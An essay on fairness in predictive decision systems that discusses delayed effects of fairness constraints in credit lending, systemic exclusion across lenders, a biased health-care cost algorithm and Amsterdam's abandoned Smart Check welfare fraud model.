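Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, tested the assumption that a fairness constraint helps the group it is meant to protect. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by *r* points if she repays and falls by *d* points if she defaults. If her chance of repaying is *ρ*, a loan changes her score by an average of

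*r* × *ρ* − *d* × (1 − *ρ*).

People who are refused a loan keep their old scores. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set the gain from repaying, *r*, at 75 points and the loss from defaulting, *d*, at 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. On average, it adds 30 points for people with an 80% chance of repaying, but subtracts 15 points at 60% and 105 points at 20%.

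With these figures, parity can help group B, do nothing for it or harm it.

| How the lender reaches parity | Change in lending to group B | Change in group B's average credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Splits 400 available loans equally | about 86 more loans to people with an 80% chance of repaying | +2.6 points |
| Approves 50% of each group | none | 0 |
| Approves 80% of each group | 300 more loans to people with a 20% chance of repaying | −31.5 points |

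The first row assumes that the lender has money for only 400 loans and would otherwise choose at random among the 700 best applicants. Group A then loses what group B gains. In the last row, the extra loans turn an average gain of 1.5 points under the original rule into a loss of 30.

Credit scores are an imperfect measure of how well people are doing. Refusing loans to group A's middle band raises that group's average score by 4.5 points, so leveling down looks like a benefit, even though 180 of the 300 people refused would have repaid.

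Liu and colleagues also ran their model on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity and ordinary profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. The constraints also do better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, because without them it would lend that group too little. A lender that wants to raise the group's scores could instead choose the policy that raises them most within a limit on lost profit.

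The model covers a single round of lending and uses assumed gains and penalties. It proves that a fairness constraint can harm the people it is meant to help, but it can't be used to estimate how often real constraints do so.

Delayed effects can also favor fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) evaluates each policy on the population it would create. Suppose a lender would just break even on some applicants from the disadvantaged group, and lending to them would make them less costly to the lender later than refusing them would. Then a policy that gives more weight to the worst-off group, without lowering anyone's approval rate, can end up better for both the group and the lender. A trade-off between their interests that appears in today's records may therefore disappear later.

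They also warn that a lender measuring success by accuracy can gain when its applicants become less creditworthy, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify.

### Refused by every lender

A wrongful refusal matters less if another lender will approve the loan. Suppose three lenders each refuse 22.7% of the 440 people in group B who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse 0.227³, or 1.2%, of these people, which is about five. If they all use the same classifier, all three refuse the same 100 people.

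Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion. They think an arbitrary decision by one firm usually isn't a serious moral concern, but shutting a person out of a wide range of opportunities is, whether or not the person belongs to a protected group. Group statistics cannot reveal the problem, because each lender has the same error rates in both cases. Equalizing those rates across groups would not solve it either, because lenders using the same corrected classifier would still refuse the same people.

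Real lenders fall between the two extremes. Even when they use different programs, those programs are often trained on the same credit files and so make similar mistakes. A regulator would have to compare the lenders' decisions about the same applicants, since no lender can do this alone.

### A health program that predicted cost

Changing what a classifier predicts can help the people it judges more than constraining its results does. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients scoring in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others in roughly the top half.

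The program did not use race to predict patients' medical costs for the next year. Its scores were well calibrated, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that may include poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

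Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When a model predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the share was 26.7%. The better-known rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a separate simulation, which replaced White patients above the original program's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy near the cutoff. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

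*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that could help choose a label in advance, based on how well a program learns from each group's records. Among high-risk patients, it found a significant racial difference when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained.

The case supports Selbst and colleagues' claim that engineers have to look beyond inputs and outputs, since an audit of the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But it also counts against the view that the classifier is the wrong thing to correct, because a different label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, without a quota or a group threshold. Changing the label would not remove the barriers that kept Black patients from getting care, and the study measured who would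 be selected but did not test whether their health improved.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair classifier for a decision that many of the people affected thought the city should not automate. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

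Amsterdam intended Smart Check to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applicants and to lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that Smart Check scored applicants on 15 features, which excluded sex, nationality and other demographic traits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

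Officials decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on each group. They measured this as the share of everyone in the group who was wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is different because it counts only the people who should not have been flagged, and gives the share of them who were.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
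| False positive rate (of those whose applications needed no investigation, share flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Equalizing the groups on that measure would still have left a gap in false positive rates. If 13.7% of all applicants in each group had been wrongly flagged, the false positive rate would have been higher for non-Dutch applicants, at about 34%, because a smaller share of their applications needed no investigation.

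The city then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and a need for investigation. The classifier now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly better at finding cases that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men.

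Part of the failure probably came from setting the threshold too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained the reversal. Chance may have contributed, since there were so few applications. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports that a researcher named Goedhart had already concluded from a 2020 study at the city that fairness formulas do not always work as promised.

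The team wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports a cost of roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

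A council of welfare recipients and advocates had told the city to drop the project in March 2022. Officials had removed age and some other variables in response to the council's feedback, but the council still held that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the algorithm was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. Equalizing the groups' shares of wrongful investigations would not have made any investigation less intrusive. This is the strongest evidence here for Green's view, though the pilot also failed because the model predicted poorly.

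### Human decisions as the alternative

Stopping Smart Check did not end the bias in Amsterdam. While preparing the model, the city had found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. The caseworkers now screen applications again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to them was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials.

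People do not reliably correct a biased score, either. Doctors had the final say over most patients in the health program, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%. Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found that judges overrode a recommendation of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. A judge's reasons are much harder to inspect than a formula, but researchers could detect this difference because they could compare the judges' decisions with the recommendations.

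Defenders can add that an unjust background does not excuse a bad classifier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Using such a model reinforces the injustice that made the group harder to predict.

These replies work well against anyone who would simply hand the decision back to officials, but less well against the Amsterdam council. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, says it had always called the old system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that it might be better to prevent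 fraud in the first place.

A city can reject Smart Check and still use prediction. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Baumann helped build a similar model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helps officials decide whom to approach with an offer of rental assistance. Bias still matters because the model can miss people who need help, but a person it wrongly selects gets an unnecessary offer rather than an investigation.

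The evidence is mixed on whether measuring a disparity leads to wider reform. In the health program, the measurements pointed directly to a better label. In Amsterdam, the measurements were enough to stop the model, but the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on bias among caseworkers.
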